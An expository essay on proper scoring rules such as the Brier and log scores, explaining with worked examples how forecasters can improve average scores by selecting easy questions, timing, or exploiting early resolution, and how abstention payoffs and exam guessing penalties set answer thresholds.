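# Choosing which questions to answer: how selection and abstention get around proper scoring rules

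## What a proper scoring rule guarantees and what it leaves open

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the eventual outcome into a number. Meteorologists use scoring rules to grade rain forecasts, and public forecasting sites use them to rank their members. The best-known rules are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets her best expected score only by reporting the probability she actually believes. This guarantee applies to each question separately and doesn't constrain which questions she answers. Since some questions are easier than others, a forecaster who is free to choose can improve her average score without knowing anything more about the world. A language model that may reply "I don't know" in a test has the same freedom.

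People worried about forecasters gaming their scores before the mathematics of proper scoring rules existed. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, observed that it is often easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the score than to work out the weather. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a formula meant to end this "hedging", one that "cannot influence the forecaster in any undesirable way". The formula achieves this as long as the set of occasions to forecast is fixed. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit a 1956 paper by John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general property that makes a scoring rule proper.

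### Strict properness, and two rules that have it

Take a yes-or-no question. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, let p be the probability the forecaster believes, and let r be the probability she reports. A scoring rule assigns a number S(r, y), and before the outcome is in she expects

p·S(r, 1) + (1 − p)·S(r, 0).

The rule is proper if no report gives her a better expected score than r = p, and strictly proper if every other report gives her a worse one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write scores as rewards to maximise, while Waghmare and Ziegel write them as penalties to minimise. Both conventions are common, and they differ only in sign.

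Some sensible-looking scoring rules are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes the most natural one, which rewards forecasters with the probability they gave to the actual outcome. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, an honest forecast of 17% earns 0.72 on average, while a dishonest 5% earns 0.80. The expected reward is linear in the reported probability, so the best report is always at one end of the scale, and someone who thinks a six is merely unlikely does best by reporting 0%.

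The Brier score, written as a loss so that lower is better, is the squared gap between report and outcome:

(r − y)².

A forecaster who says 80% loses 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. (Brier himself added up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every figure and gives a scale from 0 to 2.)

The log score, again as a loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The same 80% forecast has a loss of 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't. On the die question, an honest 17% has an average log loss of 0.45. Reporting 5% raises it to 0.54, and reporting 30% raises it to 0.50.

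The two rules differ most at the extremes. Moving from 99% to 99.9% lowers the log loss by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and raises it by 2.3 if she is wrong. A forecaster who is certain and wrong gets an infinite log loss. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, counts this against the log score for beginners, who may never recover from one early mistake. The Brier loss never exceeds 1. Under both rules, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes, but the rules can rank two imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that no amount of data removes that disagreement.

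The guarantee also assumes that the forecaster cares about her expected score. A prize for first place breaks this assumption. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a single event with a true chance of 50%, on which Alice reports 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Alice is by far the best forecaster but cannot win, because either Bob or Charlie will be closer to the outcome. If she reports 0 or 1 instead, her chance of winning rises from zero to 50%. The winner of a 2017 prediction contest on the data-science site Kaggle admitted to skewing his forecasts. Without such a prize, the honest report is the best one on every question the forecaster answers, but the guarantee doesn't determine how good a score it earns her.

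### The part of the loss that honesty cannot remove

Suppose an event has a true chance p and the forecaster reports r. With probability p she loses (1 − r)², and with probability 1 − p she loses r². Her expected Brier loss is therefore

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

Only the second term contains the report, r. It is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, which proves that the Brier score is strictly proper. The first term, p(1 − p), depends on the question, not on the report.

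If the true chance is 80%, for instance, a report of 80% has an expected loss of 0.16 and a report of 90% has an expected loss of 0.17. Exaggerating adds 0.01 to the forecaster's expected loss, and the other 0.16 comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, which she can't change by reporting a different number.

Here p can mean either the forecaster's belief or the true chance. If p is her belief, the identity explains why she should report it. If p is the true chance, the identity gives her actual expected score, and an honest report makes the second term vanish only if her belief is correct. Frongillo and colleagues use the second reading. They define a forecaster's accuracy as one minus the average squared distance between her beliefs and the true chances, and show that her expected score, written as a reward, equals that accuracy minus the average of p(1 − p) over the events. They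 treat the subtracted amount as a constant, which it is as long as everyone forecasts the same events.

Brier's example follows the identity, though he did not write it in this form. It rained on 3 occasions out of 10. A forecaster who says 30% every time scores 0.42 on his doubled scale, and one who says 20% every time scores 0.44. Halving these scores gives 0.21 and 0.22. The first is 0.3 × 0.7, and the difference of 0.01 is the square of the 0.1 gap between the second forecaster's probability and the observed frequency.

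The following table gives the loss that remains for a forecaster who knows the true chance and reports it.

| True chance p | Expected Brier loss, p(1 − p) | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.325 |
| 0.98 | 0.0196 | 0.098 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.056 |

A question's difficulty is the expected loss that remains when the forecaster reports the best available probability. A coin toss is about 25 times as difficult as an event with a 99% chance on the Brier score, and about 12 times as difficult on the log score. Difficulty is symmetric around one half, so an event with a 2% chance is as easy as one with a 98% chance.

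No strictly proper rule can give an honest forecaster the same expected score on every question. The reason is easiest to see when scores are written as rewards. For any given report, the forecaster's expected reward is a weighted average of two fixed rewards, one for each outcome, so it traces a straight line as her belief moves from 0 to 1. Each possible report has its own line. Under a proper rule, the honest report puts her on the highest line at whatever she believes, so her expected reward from honest reporting follows the upper edge of all these lines. That edge is a convex curve, which bends upwards like a hanging chain.

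Gneiting and Raftery prove that this works in both directions. Under mild technical conditions, a rule is strictly proper exactly when the expected score of an honest report, G(p), is a strictly convex function of the belief and the payments come from the tangents to that curve:

S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) and S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r).

Substituting G(p) = −p(1 − p) gives −(1 − r)² and −r², the Brier score written as a reward. If the score is written as a loss instead, the expected loss from an honest report is concave in p. Statisticians call this expected loss the entropy of the rule, and any misreport adds a non-negative amount called the divergence. For the Brier score, the entropy is p(1 − p) and the divergence is (r − p)². For the log score, they are the Shannon entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from information theory.

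A strictly convex curve has no flat stretch, so an honest forecaster always expects a higher score at some beliefs than at others. The designer of a rule can't flatten the curve, but she can tilt it by adding a payment that depends only on the outcome. This doesn't change the best report, though it may change whether answering beats leaving the question blank.

### Which questions, when, and what to report

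A forecaster on an open platform chooses which questions to answer, when to answer each one, and what probability to report. Properness applies only to the choice of probability. Its definition compares possible reports on a question she is going to answer, and does not include the option of not answering.

Skipping a question is equivalent to reporting 50% only if the scoring rule treats the two alike. On the plain Brier score, a 50% report receives a penalty of exactly 0.25 whatever happens, while an unanswered question is left out of the average. Greenberg, designing an app for practising probability judgements, wanted total uncertainty to earn zero points, and noted as a side effect that users could then skip a question by entering 50%.

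The usual measure of how much a forecaster has answered is coverage, which is the share of questions, or of a question's open time, for which there is an answer. Metaculus measures it by time, so a prediction made when the question opens and left standing gives 100% coverage, and one made a second before closing gives almost none. Under the site's older tournament rules, a member who forecast half the questions from the start and a member who forecast all of them from the halfway point both had 50% coverage. The figure therefore doesn't show whether a member was choosing which questions to answer or when to answer them.

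When a forecaster answers matters because a question's difficulty can change while it is open. An election that is too close to call in spring may be nearly settled the day before the vote. As the chance moves towards 0 or 1, p(1 − p) shrinks, so a forecaster who waited gets an easier question. Metaculus averages scores over the whole period a question is scheduled to be open and counts the time before a member's first prediction as zero. Depending on the scale, zero means no better than chance or no better than the other forecasters, so anyone who expects to score above zero gives up expected points by waiting.

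Averaging scores over time carelessly can undermine the incentive to report honestly. Metaculus gives the example of a question on whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve Yes at any moment but No only at the end. If the site averaged scores only up to the moment of resolution, a member could gain by forecasting nearly 100% in the early years, when the question could only resolve Yes, and lowering the forecast later. To prevent this, the site counts the score as zero from an early resolution until the scheduled closing date, so that each day's weight doesn't depend on the outcome. The problem would come entirely from the averaging, since the underlying log score is strictly proper.

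### Skill and difficulty in one number

Over a set of answered questions, the expected average Brier loss is the average of p(1 − p) plus the average of (r − p)², where p is the true chance of an event and r is the forecaster's reported probability. Only the second average reflects the forecaster's judgement. When two forecasters answer the same questions at the same times, the first average is identical for both and cancels in the difference between their scores, so over enough questions the forecaster whose reports were closer to the true chances gets the lower loss. When they answer different questions, the first average can differ between them and need not cancel. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations, because otherwise predictability is confounded with performance. They give the example of weather forecasts,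 where a score that is superior for one place or season may be inferior for another.

The distortion can be large. Suppose one forecaster answers only questions with a true chance of 50% and reports 50% each time. Her expected loss is 0.25, the lowest possible on those questions. A second forecaster answers only questions with a true chance of 98% and reports 80%. He is off by 18 percentage points every time, but his expected loss is only 0.0196 + 0.0324 = 0.052, which makes him look almost five times as good on a league table.

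A forecaster is calibrated if, among the events to which she gives 70%, about 70% happen, and likewise at every other level. The second forecaster fails this test because his "80%" events happen 98% of the time. *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general definition, in which a forecast is calibrated when nobody could tell the outcome from a random draw from the forecast distribution. The Weather Bureau's forecasters erred in the opposite direction from the second forecaster. In 85 forecasts that Brier tabulated, it rained on only half the occasions when they had put the chance at 80% or more.

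But calibration is a weak test of skill. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as her forecast every day is calibrated, but she doesn't tell anyone which days will be wet. Brier saw this, and added that one must also know how often a forecaster gives probabilities near 0 or 1, since those are generally the most useful forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery call this sharpness. Calibration and sharpness together are good evidence of skill on a fixed list of questions, but much weaker evidence when the forecaster chooses the questions herself, because she can get both by answering only questions that everyone is nearly certain about.

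Nobody observes p, so it is hard to measure each question's difficulty and subtract it from the loss. A closed question gives only one outcome, and "the best available probability" depends on what one thinks a forecaster could have known. On Brier's ten occasions, someone unable to tell one day from another faced an unavoidable loss of 0.21 per forecast, but the actual forecasts averaged 0.095. More than half of the loss that person would have blamed on the difficulty of the weather came from ignorance that a better forecaster could remove.

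## How picking questions improves an average score

A new answer lowers a forecaster's average loss only if its own loss is smaller than the average she already has. If she has answered n questions with an average loss of L, and her next answer has a loss of x, her new average is

(nL + x)/(n + 1) = L + (x − L)/(n + 1).

So whether answering helps her depends on how the question compares with her own record, and answering may not help even if she knows a lot about the question. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who knows that an event has a true chance of q, and reports q, still expects to lose q(1 − q), which can easily be more than L.

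### When silence beats a perfect forecast

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, worked out which questions a forecaster should skip if she only wants a low average Brier loss. Their first theorem is that a forecaster whose average is p(1 − p), with p no greater than one half, should answer only questions whose true chance is below p or above 1 − p. Every average between 0 and 0.25 can be written as p(1 − p) for some such p.

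The curve x(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.25 at x = ½ and then falls symmetrically. If q lies strictly between p and 1 − p, then q(1 − q) is larger than p(1 − p), so even a perfect forecast raises her average in expectation. An imperfect forecast r raises it further, because it adds (r − q)² to the expected loss. Because of this added loss, a question outside the range may not lower her average either. For an event with a 5% chance, a perfect forecast has an expected loss of 0.0475, but a forecast of 30% has an expected loss of 0.11.

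The second theorem is about the report instead of the true chance. Suppose her average loss is b², with b below one half, so she has done better than someone who says 50% every time. Any report strictly between b and 1 − b will then raise her average whether or not the event happens. A report's loss is the square of its distance from the outcome, which is 0 or 1, and these reports are more than b away from both. For example, if her average is 0.09, b is 0.3. A forecast of 60% loses 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, both more than 0.09.

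| Average so far | True chances on which a perfect forecast raises the average in expectation | Reports that raise the average for certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 28% to 72% | 45% to 55% |
| 0.16 | 20% to 80% | 40% to 60% |
| 0.09 | 10% to 90% | 30% to 70% |
| 0.04 | 4% to 96% | 20% to 80% |

She gains by leaving the question blank. Neither theorem gives her a reason to lie if she answers, since the honest report is still the best one.

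The table also shows that the range to avoid widens as the record improves. If two forecasters both correctly believe an event is 15% likely, the expected loss is 0.1275 for each. A forecaster with an average loss of 0.20 should answer, but one with an average of 0.05 should not, even though they may be equally well informed. A site that ranks members by average loss therefore discourages its highest-ranked members from answering the questions people are least sure about.

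### A worse forecaster at the top of the table

Suppose a site asks ten yes-or-no questions. The true chance of "yes" is 50% for five of them, 80% for three and 98% for two. Forecaster A knows every chance and answers all ten questions. Forecaster B answers only the two questions at 98%, and says 90% on both.

| True chance | Number of questions | A's expected loss on each | B's expected loss on each |
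|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.25 | no answer |
| 0.8 | 3 | 0.16 | no answer |
| 0.98 | 2 | 0.0196 | 0.026 |
| Average over answered questions | | 0.177 | 0.026 |

A is the better forecaster on both questions they share, and B doesn't answer the other eight, but A's average loss is almost seven times B's. The log score also ranks B ahead, with expected losses of 0.52 for A and 0.15 for B.

A can get her place back by copying B's choice of questions. An average of 0.177 corresponds to p = 0.23, so by the first theorem she should have skipped the five questions at 50%. Without them she expects 0.104, which corresponds to p = 0.12, so she should skip the three questions at 80% as well. Without those she expects 0.0196 and ranks above B again. Her knowledge hasn't changed, but the site has lost eight perfect forecasts.

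### Totals and averages

Adding up scores instead of averaging them changes the incentive, but the direction of the change depends on where zero falls on the scoring scale. The next table adds C, who answers no questions, and D, who knows nothing and says 50% to all ten.

| Expected score | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss (lower is better) | 0.177 | 0.026 | none | 0.25 |
| Total loss (lower is better) | 1.77 | 0.05 | 0 | 2.5 |
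| Total of 1 − loss (higher is better) | 8.23 | 1.95 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Total of 0.25 − loss (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

If the site scores by total loss, C wins by answering nothing, because an answer can only add to the total. If it awards one point minus the loss for each answer, no answer can reduce the total, so everyone should answer every question. D then earns 7.5 points for forecasts that contain no information, more than the 7 points a perfect forecaster would earn by answering seven questions.

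If each answer earns 0.25 minus its loss, saying 50% earns zero. A forecaster who knows and reports the true chance q expects to earn (q − ½)², which is never negative, so A has no reason to skip any question, and D earns nothing for his ten answers. This rule ranks the forecasters correctly in this example, but it would not if there were more easy questions. If B found twenty questions with a true chance of 98% and said 90% on all of them, he would expect 4.5 points against A's 0.73.

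Until late 2023, Metaculus ranked its members mainly by a running total of points. Sempere and Lawsen noted that under this system members generally lost points only when they were both confident and wrong. One of the two, who was then among the site's top 50 forecasters, estimated that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the community's median forecast on every question, though nobody tested this. They also checked track records and found that at least one of the top ten members had done worse per question than the community forecast. In *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* (2023, first posted in 2020), Lewis adds that a newcomer more accurate than every existing member would still have needed a long time to reach the top.

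Averaging scores removes the reward for answering more questions, but it encourages the forecaster to choose her easiest ones. If she cares only about her average, she does best in expectation by answering only the easiest question on the site.

### Few answers and luck

Selective forecasters usually have short records, and luck affects the average score more when the record is short. The loss on an honest forecast of 80% is either 0.04 or 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.24. The average loss over n independent forecasts like this has a standard deviation of 0.24/√n, which is 0.12 for four questions and 0.038 for forty.

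If a hundred equally good forecasters each answer four such questions, all different, about 41 of them will see all four events happen and finish with an average of 0.04. An equally good forecaster who answers forty questions has roughly a one in 7,500 chance of finishing that low. People who have answered few questions will therefore fill the top of a league table, even if none of them chose easy questions on purpose.

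Easy questions make this worse, because overconfidence on them takes a long time to show. *Can you cheat the Brier score?*, a 2018 essay, points out that a forecaster who says 100% for events with a 99% chance will answer quite a few questions before one of the events fails to happen. After 68 independent questions, he still has a better than even chance of a perfect average of zero. A forecaster who honestly says 99% each time can't average better than 0.0001. B benefits in the same way in the ten-question example. Both of his events have a 96% chance of happening together, which would give him an average of 0.01. If either fails to happen, his average is at least 0.41.

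Sempere and Lawsen simulated the effect of luck alone, in a tournament where 35 forecasters all answered the same ten yes-or-no questions. Ten were skilled and reported honestly, with small errors. Ten were equally skilled but pushed their forecasts a little towards 0 or 100%. Five, also skilled, changed their forecast closest to 50% to either 0 or 100% at random. The last ten were unskilled, with errors up to four times as large. Over 10,000 runs, the five who gambled on one question reached the top five places most often. The skilled, honest forecasters reached them least often, even less than the unskilled ones, some of whom got lucky.

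Lewis saw similar swings in his own results on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. On one set of about a dozen questions he finished in the top 0.1%, with a forecast closer to the outcome than the crowd's every time. On another he was well below average, mostly because of one question. Requiring a minimum number of answers reduces the effect of luck but doesn't prevent selection, since a forecaster can meet a minimum of a hundred by answering a hundred easy questions.

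### Answering late, and questions that resolve early

A forecaster can also forecast only on the easy days of a hard question. Suppose an election question is open for 100 days. The true chance is 50% for the first 50 days, then news moves it to 95% for the rest. Someone who reports the true chance every day has an expected average loss of 0.149. Someone equally well informed who waits until day 51 has an expected average loss of 0.0475, if the site averages only over the days on which a forecast was standing. Lewis describes an extreme case in which a member enters 100% on "No" the day before a question closes, when the event plainly hasn't happened, and gets a Brier loss arbitrarily close to zero.

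Averaging over a question's whole lifetime discourages waiting only if the site assigns a suitable score to the days before the first forecast. Metaculus assigns zero, which works only because zero is an unremarkable score on its scales. On the plain Brier loss, zero is a perfect score, so counting the 50 days without a forecast would improve the latecomer's average in the election example further, to 0.024.

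Questions that can resolve early, like the one about a Moon landing, cause a more serious problem, because they can make a false report the best one. Sempere and Lawsen showed this for the rule then in use on Good Judgment Open and other sites running the same company's software, which averaged daily scores only up to the day a question resolved. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, in which case the question resolves at once. Otherwise it stays open for a year and resolves No. A forecaster reports r for the first two weeks and 0% from then on. If the event happens, those two weeks are her entire record. If it doesn't, they are 2 weeks out of 52. Her expected loss is

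0.1 × (1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × r².

The expected loss is smallest at r = 0.74, so a forecaster who believes 10% should report 74%, which cuts her expected loss from 0.081 to 0.026. The distortion grows as the early window gets shorter. If an event has a 1% chance and could happen only on the first day of a two-year question, the same calculation gives a best report of 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86%, apparently because they entered the 1% as 1.) The gain is modest on less lopsided questions. If the event has a 60% chance and can happen only at the halfway point, the best report is 75%, and the expected loss falls from 0.168 to 0.15.

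The zeros that Metaculus counts after an early resolution remove this incentive. With them, the first two weeks make up 2/52 of the score whether or not the event happens, so the factor 2/52 multiplies both terms and the best report is again 10%. The zeros also confuse some members. Someone who correctly predicted an event that happened in week two gets fifty weeks of zeros averaged into her score, and enough people have complained that Metaculus explains in its FAQ why a correct forecast can get such a small score.

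It is less clear how far the flaw distorted actual forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen point to a Good Judgment Open question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, where the consensus started much higher than simple base-rate models would suggest. They doubt that anyone exploited the flaw deliberately. A single question is weak evidence either way, since forecasters may have had other reasons to expect him to go. The company behind the site told them that it already knew of the problem and had raised it during the forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, but that other participants voted against a correction. The company also said that the platform its own top forecasters use has a proper scoring rule.

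### When somebody else chooses the questions

A site can lower its members' average loss by asking easier questions, even if nobody skips any. *Can you cheat the Brier score?* describes a hypothetical competitor to Metaculus that wants a better average. Metaculus asks whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030, and the competitor asks whether it will do so before 2020. The same people, with the same knowledge, get a lower loss on the competitor's question.

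In the interview that prompted the essay, Anthony Aguirre of Metaculus gave the site's Brier score on about 80 questions as 0.072. The essay's writer doesn't suspect manipulation, but the score is hard to interpret without the list of questions. It would be close to the best expected score if every event had a true chance of 8% or 92%, but poor if many had chances of 1% or 99%.

The mix of questions can also determine who ranks first when every forecaster answers every question. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 50 questions that have a base rate of 50% and 50 questions about rare events that have a base rate of 5%. One forecaster predicts the rare-event questions perfectly and reports the base rate on the rest. Her loss is zero on the rare-event questions and 0.25 on the others, for an average of 0.125. A second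 forecaster reports the base rate on the rare-event questions, for an average loss of 0.0475, but reduces his loss on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15. His overall average is about 0.1, so he ranks higher.

This result depends on the equal split. If fewer than about a third of the questions were of the 50% kind, the forecaster who foresees rare events would rank first. Paleka and colleagues go further and claim that no amount of skill on very rare events can make up for failing to tell 40% events from 60% events. With equal numbers of each, that is true only of events rarer than about 1%. Telling 40% from 60% lowers the loss by 0.01, from 0.25 to 0.24, while perfect foresight on a 5% event lowers the loss by 0.0475.

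Meteorologists ran into the same difficulty when they pooled stations with different climates. They often report a skill score, which is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier loss to the loss of a reference forecast that always gives the long-run frequency of the event. A score of zero is supposed to mean no skill. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagined two islands where the best anyone can do is state the local climate. When they pooled both islands, the skill score was above zero, and it rose as the difference between the climates increased.

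The pooled reference is wrong for both places, so forecasters can beat it by knowing only the local averages. Suppose the chance of a warm day is 90% on one island and 10% on the other. A forecaster who always states the local chance loses an average of 0.09 a day. Always stating the pooled frequency, 50%, loses 0.25, so the forecaster's skill score is 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64.

Pooling also gives more weight to places where the event is more uncertain. In another of their simulations, forecasts were useless on one island and good on the other. They scored yes-or-no forecasts on a scale where random guessing earns 0 and perfection earns 1. When the event was about equally rare on both islands, the pooled score was 0.19, close to the midpoint between the two islands' scores. When the event became nine times more common on the island with good forecasts, the pooled score rose to 0.50, although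 that island's own score rose only from 0.42 to 0.53.

The effect is large in real data too. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of rain forecasts across the United States and got 0.415 from the pooled data. When they sorted locations into six climate groups, scored each group separately and took a weighted average, they got about 0.28. They recommend this kind of grouping where there is enough data, or else asking about events that are equally common everywhere, such as rainfall in the top tenth for that location. They also suggest checking that a forecast that only states the climate scores zero.

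### Picking cases after the outcome

In the cases so far, except early resolution, whoever chose the questions didn't know the answers, and honest reporting remained the best policy on each question that counted. If someone picks the questions after seeing the outcomes, honest reporting is no longer guaranteed to be best, even under a strictly proper rule. Suppose a forecaster's report counts only if the event occurs. If she thinks the event has probability p and reports r, her expected squared-error loss is p(1 − r)². She minimizes it by reporting 100%, however unlikely she thinks the event is.

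More generally, suppose a forecast counts with weight v if the event happens and weight w if it doesn't. She then minimises v·p(1 − r)² + w·(1 − p)r², and the best report is

r = vp / (vp + w(1 − p)).

This equals p for every p only if v = w. The early-resolution flaw is an instance of the formula, which gives 74% when p = 0.1, v = 1 and w = 2/52. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the corresponding result for forecasts of a quantity such as wind speed, where the best report is the forecaster's true distribution multiplied by the weights and rescaled.

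They also ran a simulation to see how badly this can mislead. A perfect forecaster knows everything knowable about each of 10,000 outcomes. An "extremist" knows the same things but always adds a large constant to the forecast. Over all the cases, the perfect forecaster's mean squared error is 0.67 and the extremist's is 6.96. But the extremist looks better over the cases with the highest 5% of outcomes, with an error of 1.61 against the perfect forecaster's 2.12. The ranking under the log score reverses in the same way. The reversal occurs only when outcomes are hard to predict, and when the signal is strong, the perfect forecaster scores better even on the extreme cases.

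People often judge forecasters only after a disaster, when they ask who saw it coming. Lerch and colleagues mention the economists who became famous for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, and the Italian scientists convicted of manslaughter for not warning of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. (Higher courts later acquitted the scientists.) If people evaluate forecasts only after disasters, a forecaster who always predicts one will look wise. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, a 2023 paper, argues that grouping forecasts by outcome biases the evaluation even if none are discarded.

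Sorting cases by the forecast, as a calibration check does, is safe because the forecaster made her forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. To evaluate forecasts of extremes, Lerch and colleagues recommend scoring every case with a rule that puts more weight on the forecast probabilities of extreme values. Such rules can remain proper, and under them the perfect forecaster in the simulation again scores better than the extremist.

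Tests of language models can unintentionally select questions by outcome. To avoid waiting years for answers, researchers often test a model on questions that have already resolved. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one such dataset, which covered resolutions between June 2023 and January 2024, had resolved early. One was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. It could be in the dataset only if the answer was Yes, since a No would not be known until 2036. In another dataset, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for a similar reason. A model that infers that the questions have already resolved can answer these without forecasting.

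### Choosing where effort pays

Being selective can be reasonable, because a forecaster's time is limited and an hour spent on a question that nobody can improve on is wasted. The psychologist Philip Tetlock advises readers of *Superforecasting* (2015) to "focus on questions where your hard work is likely to pay off". Sempere and Lawsen quote this advice and object that if people need certain questions answered, finding easier ones to score well on is not a skill worth rewarding. Lewis thinks it is partly good for forecasters to go where the consensus is weak, although it makes their records harder to compare.

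Much of the disagreement arises because a question can be worth answering for two reasons: research would improve on the public forecast, or the answer would lower the forecaster's average loss. Suppose the public forecast for an event is 60%, and a week of research would reveal that the true chance is 80%. The research lowers the expected loss from 0.20 to 0.16. For a second event, the public forecast is 97% and research would reveal a true chance of 98%, which lowers the expected loss by only 0.0001, to 0.0196. A forecaster who wants her work to be useful should research the first event, but one who wants to lower an average loss of 0.10 should skip it and answer the second.

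Tetlock's advice is therefore sound for a forecaster deciding how to spend her time, provided she is rewarded for improving on what people would otherwise believe. An average Brier loss doesn't measure that improvement, so the advice doesn't justify getting a low average by choosing easy questions. The advice also assumes that the people who want forecasts don't mind which questions get answered. A government that asks about the risk of a war needs an answer to that question, even if research would yield more on other questions. For such cases, Sempere and Lawsen suggest requiring everyone to forecast on every question. That removes the incentive to pick easy ones, but also makes forecasters spend time on questions where they have nothing to add.

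## When declining to answer carries a fixed payoff

A site can let forecasters abstain and give them a fixed score each time they do. If the site chooses that score well, skipping a hard question no longer makes a forecaster look better than she is. The arithmetic is simplest for questions with one right answer, such as those in an exam.

### The answer threshold

Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer lose λ points and an abstention earn a points. If a student thinks her best answer has a chance q of being right, she expects q − λ(1 − q) points from answering. That is more than a when

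q > (a + λ)/(1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the answer threshold. It lies between 0 and 1 as long as abstaining has a higher payoff than a wrong answer and a lower payoff than a right one. The table below sets a = 0 and adds a student's expected payoff from answering when she is 60% sure and when she is 95% sure.

| Penalty λ | Answer threshold | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 95% sure |
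|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

A designer can get the same thresholds without penalties by giving points for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns t, the threshold is t. This is equivalent to a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer and nothing for abstaining, as Moon (2026) notes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, a study of language models that received such a rule in the prompt. Subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t turns the first rule into the second.

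Engineers derived this threshold for machines that read printed characters and could reject a character instead of guessing. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits his 1970 paper with the model in which the machine minimises the total loss from errors and rejections. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) states Chow's rule, which is to reject a case whenever the probability of the most likely answer is below a threshold set by the relative losses from an error and a rejection. If a right answer carries no loss, the threshold is one minus the ratio of the rejection loss to the error loss. In the exam, abstaining scores 1 − a less than a right answer and an error scores 1 + λ less, which gives the formula above with a = 0 as the simplest case.

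Chow also worked out how many right answers a machine loses for each error it avoids by rejecting cases. At a threshold of 0.75, the machine would be right on three out of four of the cases it only just rejects. Rejecting a hundred of them avoids 25 errors and loses 75 right answers, which breaks even if a right answer earns one point and an error loses three. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) gives the general rule that, on a graph of errors against rejections, the slope at any point is the chance of error at which the machine starts rejecting.

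Hellman and Raviv add a limit on how often a machine should reject. If the machine answered a case it rejects, its chance of error would be at least one minus the threshold. The share of cases it rejects therefore can't exceed the error rate it would have if it answered every case, divided by one minus the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, a machine that would get 10% of cases wrong if it answered them all should reject at most 40%. If it rejects more, its probabilities are wrong or it isn't following the rule.

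### Exam penalties for guessing

A penalty of 0.25 is the classic one for exam questions with five options. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives the general formula for a test with R right answers, W wrong answers and C options per question:

score = R − W/(C − 1).

A student gets 25 questions right and 12 wrong on a five-option test and leaves 13 blank. Her score is 25 − 12/4 = 22. The formula is based on the assumption that students either know an answer or guess at random among all five options. If so, 12 wrong answers suggest 15 guesses, 3 of them lucky, and the penalty subtracts those 3 points.

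A blind guess among five options is worth 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0, the same as a blank. More generally, a penalty of 1/(C − 1) gives an answer threshold of 1/C, which is the chance that a blind guess is right. A student's probabilities for the C options add up to 1, so at least one of them must be 1/C or more, and her best answer always meets the threshold. A rational student who wants the highest expected score therefore never does better by leaving a question blank, which is the central result of *To Guess or Not to Guess* (Budescu and Bar-Hillel, 1993).

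Any partial knowledge makes guessing worthwhile. In one of Frary's exercises, a student can rule out two of the five options on each of 24 questions and guesses among the rest. She expects 8 right answers and 16 wrong ones, for a net gain of 4 points after the penalty for wrong answers. For years, test instructions told students not to guess if they were unsure, and those who obeyed lost points as a result. The psychometrician Frederick Davis objected to such instructions in 1967, and by the time Frary wrote, most instructions encouraged students to guess whenever they could eliminate an option.

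Budescu and Bar-Hillel, quoted in *Multiple-choice math tests* (Andrà and Magnano, 2011), say that a test maker needs a penalty larger than 1/(C − 1) to discourage guessing, where C is the number of options. With five options and a penalty of 1, a student should answer only if the chance of being right is above 0.5, so a student who has narrowed the choice to three equally likely options should leave the question blank. If no options are listed, even a penalty of 0.25 can make abstaining worthwhile, because the best guess may have less than a 20% chance of being right.

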